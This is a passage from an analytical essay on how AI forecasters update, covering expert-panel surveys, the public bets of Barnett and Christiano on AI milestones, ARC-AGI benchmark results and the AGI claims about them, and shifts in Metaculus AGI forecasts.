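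The panel came closer on the time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. In Wave 8, the median expert expected the longest horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly reaching the forecast with more than seven months left. Most members had probably answered the impact question by 8 May, so this result can't explain much of the change in their answers.

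### Were the long-run shifts too small?

Whether people surprised this often should have moved more than 0.2 of a level depends on how much the pace of progress affects each person's view of AI's impact. The full expert panel's probability that AI reaches Level 9 or above rose from 32% in the first wave to 35% in Wave 8. An example with two hypothetical experts shows why nobody can say whether that rise is too small.

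Both experts start with a 32% chance of Level 9 or above, and both give fast AI progress a 25% chance. The first puts the chance of Level 9 or above at 56% if progress is fast and 24% if it is not, and the second puts it at 80% and 16%. Both pairs give the same starting forecast, since 0.25 × 56 + 0.75 × 24 = 32 and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 16 = 32. If a run of good benchmark results raises both experts' chance of fast progress to 35%, the first should move to about 35% and the second to about 38%. If both then report 35%, the first has made the full update that their conditional forecasts imply, and the second has made about half of theirs.

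Real experts probably differ in this way. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of progress. An expert who thinks institutions will take decades to make use of AI can be badly wrong about a benchmark and still have little reason to change a 2040 forecast. Without the expert's conditional forecasts, an outsider can't tell this expert from someone who is ignoring the evidence.

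### The conditional forecasts in Wave 9

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

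| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are stated conditionals for a long-run forecast about AI, which the second round of the impact question lacked. But the scenarios describe the world in 2030, so the direct test has to wait until then. Suppose one member holds the median figures for 2100, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Leaving out the panel's middle scenario, the member gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. The member's overall forecast should then be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4%. If progress turns out to be rapid, the forecast should rise by 6 points.

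Wave 9 would also allow an earlier test, because members forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Like the likelihoods that Tetlock collected, these forecasts can be used in a calculation by Bayes' rule. Suppose the actual figure is $31 billion and the member is uncertain by roughly 20% either way in both scenarios. That figure is about 1.8 times as likely under rapid progress, so the member's chance of rapid progress should rise from 25% to about 37%, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 should then rise from 4% to 5%. The institute could check this once the FBI reports its total for 2026, if it asks members for new forecasts of rapid progress and catastrophe.

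These answers have the same ambiguity as the conditional questions in the 2023 project. The Forecasting Research Institute treats the difference between the scenarios as the extra risk that rapid progress creates, but calculating an update ratio requires knowing what the member would believe on learning that progress had been rapid.

An event can also matter to forecasters without resolving a question. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute decided this did not count, because the models were already public. A forecaster whose crux was whether governments would intervene has learned most of the answer,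 and may update long before the question resolves.

### What members meant by a 23% share

The calculations for Wave 9 require each member's probability of rapid progress. In LEAP's best-known question, members instead estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. The first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper nevertheless said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would look most like the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

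That percentage can be far from the member's own probability. For example, a member might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% if it is not. If the member gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the best answer is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%. A member with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

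Nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, has admitted to misreading it. If the report confuses a share of panelists with a probability, as titotal argues, many respondents probably made the same mistake.

The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. It defended asking about the panel's verdict on two grounds. The verdict can be scored in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true, and the question separates what a stubborn expert believes from what that expert thinks the other experts will say. The institute said the error did not affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the survey.

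The corrected wording still leaves a problem in measuring updating. If the panel's votes decide which scenario happened, members will be voting on their own cruxes. Someone who said rapid progress would move their forecast to 10% could vote in 2030 that progress had been moderate, then claim they had no reason to update. Researchers should therefore judge each member's updating by the panel's overall verdict, and show members the same scenario descriptions they read in 2026.

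Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the wording, raised another in a comment on titotal's post. Even the slow scenario has household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, which Bouchard considers very unlikely. Members who read this as the minimum plausible progress could raise all their expectations. Because the question asks for the best match, members who expect less progress can still choose "slow", which then covers everything from near-stagnation to robots doing housework. If Wave 9 used the same scenarios, the 2% chance of catastrophe after slow progress is an average over very different outcomes.

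titotal suggests that the institute ask members directly for their own probability of each scenario, and then ask what they expect the panel to say. The institute can't score the direct answer, but an implied update needs only a probability that the member actually holds. Dropping the old question altogether would make it impossible to compare new answers with those from 2025, so the institute would do best to ask both versions in the same wave. The difference between a member's two answers would also show how much that member trusts the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happens.

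## Two public bets on near-term AI milestones

Two public bets on near-term AI milestones appeared in early 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Anyone can read what the bettors predicted and what they wrote afterwards. In the first bet, Matthew Barnett published long-run forecasts before and after he conceded, but never a conditional forecast. In the second, Paul Christiano stated conditional forecasts and the question has resolved, but he does not seem to have published a new long-run forecast.

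### Seven milestones

In spring 2022, a post on the forum put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study trends in AI, thought this was far too high. In Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a deadline:

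- An AI system scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, the benchmark of exam questions.
- A developer trains a single model with more than 10^30 calculations, or with $1 billion worth of computing at cloud prices.
- An AI system scores above 90% on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI system solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one attempt at each.
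- An AI system wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at roughly human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

For the 1 January 2026 deadline, they offered even odds, and a forum member called Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500. For the 1 January 2030 deadline, they asked the other side to risk three times as much as they did, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500.

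The odds of a bet only set a limit on what each person believed. Barnett and Besiroglu needed more than a 25% chance of winning for the 2030 bet to be worth taking, and Barnett said soon afterwards that he expected to lose it. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would arrive. As one commenter pointed out, someone who shared the original post's 30% could have been less sure than that and turned the bet down, so the 2030 offer hardly contradicted the post. A win would also have earned Helm-Burger less than 4% a year if he had set his stake aside, and people who expect a catastrophe may doubt that they will be around to spend their winnings.

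### Why losing was weaker evidence than winning

Barnett and Besiroglu said what they were disputing but not how much they would change their views if they lost. Barnett told a commenter that he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't wash dishes, drive well or solve mathematics word problems. By that reasoning, AGI is almost certainly not coming soon if AI fails to reach these milestones, but reaching them would not imply that AGI is near. Barnett also said, before AI had reached any of the milestones, that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy.

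Suppose a sceptic gives the post's claim a 10% chance of being true. They think there is a 95% chance that at least two milestones will arrive by 2026 if the claim is true, and a 45% chance if it is false. The overall chance is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%, so the sceptic would accept even odds. Their probability for the claim would fall to 1% if they won the bet and rise to 19% if they lost.

After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now accept the post's timeline of three to seven years, since he had lost the bet designed to test it. The example shows that this goes too far, because losing could reasonably double the probability the sceptic gives the claim and still leave that probability low.

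### Barnett's early concession

A few months after the offer, a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, but he moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. He explained that he had finally downloaded the MATH problems and found many of them so routine that ordinary calculation software could solve them. He had thought the benchmark was very hard partly because the previous best score was 6.9%, but he now noticed that this score came from a version of GPT-2, a much weaker model.

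This resembles the first of Tetlock's seven defences, that the conditions of the forecast were never really met. The defence is fairly good here, because anyone can check how hard the problems are, and Barnett blamed himself for not looking sooner. But he looked only after the result went against him. If models had still scored near 7%, he would probably have gone on treating MATH as evidence that AI was bad at mathematics. A commenter who expected to win the bet replied that the new score showed language models had been more capable all along than people had thought, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner. The commenter offered to bet again with MATH replaced by something closer to what Barnett had meant. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and didn't want to do the research for a replacement.

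In March 2023 Barnett reviewed the other milestones and decided he had chosen most of them badly. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. Computing power for training was doubling every six months, fast enough to reach the second milestone within three and a half years. Incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. Even 100,000 miles between major driving mistakes was a low standard, since most people drive further than that in their lives. He still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot.

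Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. He didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and thought any win would probably be on a technicality. Besiroglu did not concede until that December. The bet never formally resolved, so Barnett's concession was based on his forecast of the outcome.

Suppose the sceptic in the example learns that the milestones were easy, with an 80% chance of arriving even if the post's claim was false, rather than the 45% first assumed. Losing the bet should then raise the sceptic's probability for the claim from 10% to only about 12%, instead of 19%. This reassessment removes most of the update whether it is honest or merely convenient. If the sceptic had written down the 45% beforehand, anyone could see how much of the missing update came from revising it.

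### What moved Barnett's long-run forecast

Barnett's long-run forecast changed a great deal. In the discussion after his concession, he said that his median date depended on what people meant by AGI.

| Barnett's median date for | Before | March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that scores very highly on college exams | About 2030 | 2025 |
| AI that radically transforms the human condition | About 2070 | 2047 |

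The second row is the one that matters for the dispute over dangerous AI, and it shows a large change, with the expected wait falling from nearly 50 years to about 25. But we can't credit the change to the bet, because Barnett had already published the 2047 date in *Updating my AI timelines* in December 2022. That date was for what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year or has a comparable effect. None of the six reasons he gave was a milestone in the bet.

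The first reason was his own experience with ChatGPT and similar models, which convinced him that reliable step-by-step reasoning was a smaller obstacle than he had thought. He had also built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and he now took more seriously the possibilities that AI would speed up AI research and that companies would spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. Almost everyone else was shortening their timelines too. Finally, he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years, down from about 20.

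If Barnett had built the whole 20 years into his old date, his revised opinion about regulators could account for 10 to 17 years of the 23-year shift in his median. A study that compared his forecasts before and after the bet would then have wrongly attributed that part of the shift to the performance of language models. He gave his reasons only briefly and didn't say how much each one counted, so nobody else can divide the 23 years among them.

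### The Olympiad bet and its likelihood ratio

Christiano also bet separately with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the IMO milestone in Barnett's list. Both men have written about the dangers of advanced AI for many years, but they disagreed about how it would arrive. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with large economic effects well before the most dangerous systems. Yudkowsky thought it could advance much more abruptly, which is often called a hard takeoff. In November 2021 they looked for a question that would resolve soon and on which they would make different predictions.

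Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed to bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. According to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in February 2022, Christiano gave this an 8% chance, close to the 8.6% that experts gave the same milestone in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament later that year. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked no money, but the winner would receive what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning that other people should trust his view somewhat more.

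Yudkowsky gave an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI wins gold, the likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's view, so an observer who started evenly split between the two views should give Yudkowsky's 67%. If no AI wins, the ratio is 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the same observer should give Christiano's view 52%. Christiano stood to lose much more of the observer's confidence because he had given the event the lower probability.

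The ratio depends heavily on how much thought each person gave to the question. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it within the same week after looking at old IMO problems and medal cutoffs, although he had learned nothing new about AI. If he had stayed at 4%, the ratio would have been 4, and the observer would have moved to 80%. Some of the credit at stake therefore depended on how well each man knew the contest.

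Christiano first wrote that someone who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won. A commenter called this far too much, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and proposed a factor of about 1.05, which would move the observer only from 50% to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much and moved his remark to a footnote. The doubling assumes that 8% and 16% accurately reflect the two men's broader views, but estimates based on a few hours' thought about mathematics problems may not.

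### Christiano said in advance how he would move

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his own long-run forecasts, which bettors rarely do. The last column below shows what he should think if no AI won, calculated from his 8% and the averaging rule in the first section.

| Christiano's forecast | In 2022 | If an AI wins gold | If none does (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
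| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

He offered the numbers as rough guesses. Taken literally, the second row implies that he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be hard as if it would not. Yudkowsky published no equivalent numbers, so we could test only one of the two men, even with a complete record of what happened next.

Christiano cautioned that a sudden jump in automated mathematics would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete, because researchers had put little effort into automated mathematics. He also had no long trend in AI mathematics to extrapolate, and he thought that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods. The competitive fields were more central to their dispute, but they hadn't found a disagreement about any of them that they could bet on.

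He also distinguished between versions of "yes". A silver or bronze medal would not change his view. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but "somewhat" less. Committing to these distinctions in advance makes later reinterpretation easier to detect, although he didn't give a figure for the smaller update.

### The July 2025 result

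In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, each company's system solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold.

Earlier that year, Christiano had explained how he would judge the bet, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page where traders bet on the same question in play money. The results appear to meet his conditions:

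- **No partial credit.** Each problem is worth seven points, so 35 points means five complete solutions.
- **4.5 hours for each day's three problems.** OpenAI said that its model worked in two sessions of that length without tools or internet access, and Google's system kept to the same limit.
- **Defensible grading.** Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and agreed on the scores. The contest's own graders marked Google's, and the IMO's president confirmed the result.
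- **A system fixed before the contest.** Christiano had said he would give companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week, and both announced their results within a week of the contest's start.

The weakest point is whether the companies followed Christiano's rules, which didn't allow a company to make a hundred attempts and report the best one. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mowshowitz quotes, warned that results like these depend greatly on such conditions, and he declined to comment on any result whose methods a company hadn't disclosed in advance. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies on this. Christiano accepted the result, according to a commenter under his original post, and the play-money market resolved yes.

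Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest under the rule Christiano set in 2022. He had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving such a problem, and this prediction held, though Yudkowsky had never given a competing figure. The smaller, unquantified update therefore applies, because it covers a gold medal in one year without the hardest problem. Christiano's forecast of a hard takeoff should rise above 30% but by less than the full 20 points, and his forecast of transformative AI by 2040 should rise by less than 15 points.

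### What the two men said afterwards

Neither man seems to have said publicly how the result changed his view of the larger dispute. Christiano appears only to have confirmed the outcome. In 2025, a reader returning to his post admitted losing track of what the original disagreement was about.

If Christiano published new figures, they would reflect much more than the gold medal. Mowshowitz remarks that by July 2025 many people had gone far past a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and some gave 40% for dates as early as 2029. If Christiano now said 60%, that would be well above the figure he had said a gold medal would lead him to, but other news could explain most of the rise.

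Much of the news about the medal also arrived early. A Google system reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and at one point before the 2025 contest, traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance of gold at 45%. Christiano had said that a silver medal on its own would not move him. But if he had agreed with the traders, his own conditionals would have implied a 0.45 × 50 + 0.55 × 28.3 = 38% chance of a hard takeoff. In that case, asking him just before and just after the July 2025 result would have missed 8 points of the 20-point rise that gold implied. In his comment about the silver medal, he also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, but he said nothing there about takeoff.

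People also disagreed about what the medal meant. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), argued that existing systems already performed at this level, noting that a Google model had solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad that May. Mowshowitz thought the method mattered more than the medal. OpenAI said its system was a general-purpose language model, not one built for the IMO. Christiano had expected that any gold would probably come from a more traditional theorem-proving program, in a year when four solved problems were enough.

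Both arguments make it harder to hold Christiano to his 2022 figures. A general-purpose model is more impressive than the program he had imagined, which might justify a larger update on transformative AI. On takeoff, though, the way the medal arrived may favour his side. The score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year, and one mathematician in Mowshowitz's post observed that AI reached problems of about an hour and a half when METR's trend in time horizons implied it would. Yudkowsky won the bet because the milestone came sooner than Christiano expected, but it didn't come very abruptly. If Christiano now said that the result had barely changed his view of takeoff, this could be reasonable, but someone who was just defending a view would say the same thing.

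### Why one bet settles so little

These bets set their terms in advance much more carefully than most disagreements about AI do. Barnett and Besiroglu specified that the robot must have an error rate below 1%, and that in a dispute they would email the researchers who built it. Christiano explained how he would divide up the time if a company reported how long its system took on some problems but not others. Without these rules, the loser could have argued for years about whether the milestone had arrived.

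Exact terms make a bet's outcome clear, but they don't make it strong evidence about the larger question. Suppose Yudkowsky's view is right, and the two men bet on many unrelated questions, with Yudkowsky always giving 16% and his opponent 8%. Yudkowsky would win 16% of the time, and each win would double an observer's odds that his view is right. Each loss would divide those odds by about 1.1. An observer who started evenly split would need roughly 85 such questions, on average, to become 95% confident in Yudkowsky's view.

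Christiano and Yudkowsky found one bet to make. Christiano said he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets. He had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky would have a comparable amount to lose. Yudkowsky had named several things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years and $10 trillion spent on training one model. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend that much on one model until people had dealt with the risk of misaligned AI, and he struggled to write terms for a bet on the economic doubling under which Yudkowsky could collect much before the end of the world.

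## Benchmarks and AGI definitions: when a threshold is met and the forecast does not follow

Unlike Barnett and Christiano, the makers of an AI benchmark have no opponent who can ask them to concede, so they can decide for themselves what it means when a system passes their test. Critics often accuse them of moving the goalposts, and the written record of one benchmark, ARC-AGI, supports part of that charge. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's date for "weakly general AI" moved later for a year while AI systems improved quickly. Most of that shift was arithmetic, though it looks like a worse case of moving the goalposts.

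### Three responses to a pass

When an AI system passes a benchmark that a forecaster has treated as a test of AGI, the forecaster can change their long-run forecast, say the test was never enough to show AGI, or name a harder test. Forecasters often do two of these at once.

Dates help to tell the responses apart. To see whether a forecast moved, we need one forecast from before systems passed the test and one from after, both about the same event under the same definition. The claim that a test was never sufficient is believable if the person made it before the pass, but it is probably reinterpretation if it appears only afterwards. For a harder test, we need to know whether its maker announced it before or after systems passed the old one.

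Forecasters who said beforehand that passing a benchmark would not prove AGI is coming may still need to update when AI passes it. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. They think AI will pass a new benchmark within a year with 60% probability if AGI is coming by 2030, and 15% if it is not. When AI passes, their forecast should rise to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.12) = 50%. That is still far from certainty, so they are right that the pass doesn't prove AGI is coming. But staying at 20% would imply that the pass was equally likely either way, which contradicts the probabilities they gave beforehand.

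### What Chollet said ARC-AGI would show

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version of the benchmark in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, explains that he wanted a test that could compare AI systems with each other and with people. On whether he proposed it as an adequate measure of intelligence, the dialogue says only that the test is a project in progress.

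Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the benchmark and tests commercial models. The foundation has released two more versions, and AI systems have gone from failing scores to nearly perfect ones faster on each version than on the one before.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest; 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024; 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 |
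| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% for o3 in spring 2025; 24% for that year's contest winner | 95.0% for Astra in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Below 1% at launch; 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July | 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra in September 2026, depending on the software around it |

The contest scores come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, and most of the 2026 scores from ARC Prize's *Results*.

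*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's December 2024 report on that year's contest, noted that nobody had won the $600,000 grand prize in five months and called this strong evidence that the solution to AGI did not yet exist. In the same month o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's reaction that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". But in January 2025 Chollet wrote that the first version of the benchmark had been the simplest possible test of adapting to new problems. He said that failing it showed a near-total inability to adapt, but passing it gave rather little information about how close a system was to human intelligence.

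An unbeaten benchmark can be strong evidence that AGI has not arrived even if a beaten one is only weak evidence that it has. An AGI would almost certainly have won the prize, but a system far short of AGI might win it too. For the same reason, Barnett learned less from losing a bet than he would have from winning it. Outside researchers had also made Chollet's point before o3 appeared. *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* argued in March 2024 that a system could solve the puzzles without human-level problem-solving, partly because the puzzles are so much simpler than the real world.

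Chollet gave no year for AGI in any of these remarks, including those about the simplicity of the first version, so they can't show whether his long-run forecast moved as far as the scores warranted. In a 2024 interview, he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into large language models, but he didn't say what date had been delayed. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived that interview after Astra's launch. He said of o3 that intuitions must change, but not by how much. His remarks do show that he reacted strongly to o3 at once and qualified its importance within three weeks.

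### When a new threshold is legitimate

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after o3's result. Work on it had probably begun before that result, since building a benchmark usually takes longer than three months, though the dates alone suggest a moved goalpost. There is clearer evidence that ARC-AGI-3 was planned before its predecessor was beaten. The foundation was writing about a preview of it in August 2025, and the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 that year reached only 24%. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also described what the new version would add. The earlier versions use static puzzles, whereas ARC-AGI-3 puts the system in a small game with no instructions, so it has to explore, discover the goal and plan.

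A harder test is legitimate if forecasters announce it early and explain what the old one left out, but they should still update on the old one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of AGI by some date, and AI then passes three successive benchmarks, each pass being independent of the others and twice as likely if AGI is coming by that date. The forecast should rise to 47%. A forecaster who always proposes another benchmark could stay at 10% throughout, even though each new test would look reasonable on its own.

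People can also disagree about whether a system has met the old threshold. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the $700,000 grand prize required 85% on hidden puzzles, from a program running offline for at most 12 hours on four modest graphics chips. Commercial models can't enter under those rules. Astra scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with far more computing power. Case and Danger scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard in late 2026 by combining their own program with the previous year's winner (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). Anyone who named "solving ARC-AGI-2" as a crux without specifying a limit on computing power could now argue either that it has been solved or that it hasn't.

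### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI launched Astra in early September 2026 and, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Kamradt's colleagues published their own analysis the same day and did not accept that this made the model AGI.

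ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra's results come from one family of games with fixed rules and definite goals, so they can't show that it could learn any skill. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The games don't measure that either, and TNW reports that Astra did no better than the model it replaced on a broad index of capabilities run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

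Part of the dispute concerns the harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and lets the model keep only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9% in OpenAI's preferred set-up, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, though many reports used the 99.9%.

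ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and Astra did not. I don't think this is a strong reason to withhold the label, because the 99.9% score counts under a rule Chollet stated a few weeks earlier. He said in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, and that only software built for the benchmark was off limits. TNW says that the Provider Adapter uses documented features any developer can call.

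ARC Prize's better defence is that it never promised that a perfect score would mean AGI, which it says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. The public message was more mixed. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that the foundation had presented the test as a warning of true AGI. In that article, Chollet himself made a milder claim, that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The best score then rose from below 1% to at least 62.7% in under six months, and the foundation, with Chollet reviewing the text, called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in capability. In words, at least, he followed his stated conditional, but he attached no number to it, so nobody can say whether he changed his mind by the right amount.

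The foundation also admitted that one of its predictions had failed, which Tetlock's experts rarely did. Before the launch, it had expected people to need fewer moves than AI even when AI could finish the games. In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The next threshold will be harder to defend by pointing to when it was set, because Chollet and his colleagues are choosing it after the pass. In the Astra post, the foundation said it was still exploring what to test next, including open-ended innovation, which Case and Danger give as the subject of ARC-AGI-4. Chollet and his colleagues could protect themselves by writing down now how a high score would affect their forecasts. Google's and Anthropic's latest models passed 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, and ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

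Readers also argued on the forum Hacker News, where intenex was willing to call Astra AGI if it was as far ahead as claimed, and asked doubters what it would still have to do. One answered that it had to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Another replied that language models had been passing that test for a year or two.

### The Metaculus date that moved later

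The Turing test is one of the conditions for the best-known crowd forecast of AGI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for the date of the first single, unified system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test as hard as the one for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to;
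- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus originally used "artificial general intelligence" in the question's title and later switched to a milder label. A forecaster asked about AGI today may therefore have a much harder standard in mind than the one that applied to the older forecasts.

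| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI, median | Middle half of the probability | General AI (stricter question), median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | Dec 2025 – May 2030 | |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | Jan 2026 – June 2030 | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | Nov 2026 – March 2032 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | | October 2032 |
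| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | Sept 2026 – Nov 2029 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weaker question's median moved to a date 16 months later, while the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from a small fraction to over 90%.

The question's strict criteria explain why the forecast date can fall well after the abilities arrive. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market tied to this question, bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it alone has an opponent trying to catch the system out. Somebody also has to run these tests on one system, and AI companies have little reason to. But the criteria stayed the same throughout, so they can explain a moving date only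 if forecasters were gradually realising that nobody would run the tests.

Changes in who was forecasting explain less of the shift. The number of forecasters rose from 1,674 in August 2025 to about 1,700 the following June. Even if 100 newcomers had put all their probability after the old median, the combined median would have moved only to the 53rd percentile of the old distribution, less than five months later. This calculation weights all forecasters equally, but Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so people who returned to revise their forecasts may have mattered more than newcomers.

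The passage of time explains the most. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that the system would appear by 9 January 2026. Suppose that nothing qualified and that forecasters learned nothing else. By 20 June 2026, about a third of the original probability was on dates that had already passed. The remaining two thirds must be rescaled to 100%, so the new median is the date that splits that remainder in half, roughly the old 67th percentile. Interpolating between the published quartiles puts that date in about May 2029.

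The actual median that June was June 2028. The passage of time alone should have made the date about 25 months later, but it moved only 14, so the news of those ten months brought the forecast about 11 months closer than it would otherwise have been. Anyone who compared only the medians would have concluded that the crowd had become more sceptical of AI, when it had become less sceptical.

The stricter question supports this reading. Its median was so far in the future that hardly any of its probability was on dates that passed over the winter, and it moved four months earlier between October 2025 and June 2026, while the weaker question's median moved eight months later. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, The Decoder reported that the stricter question's median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a single year.

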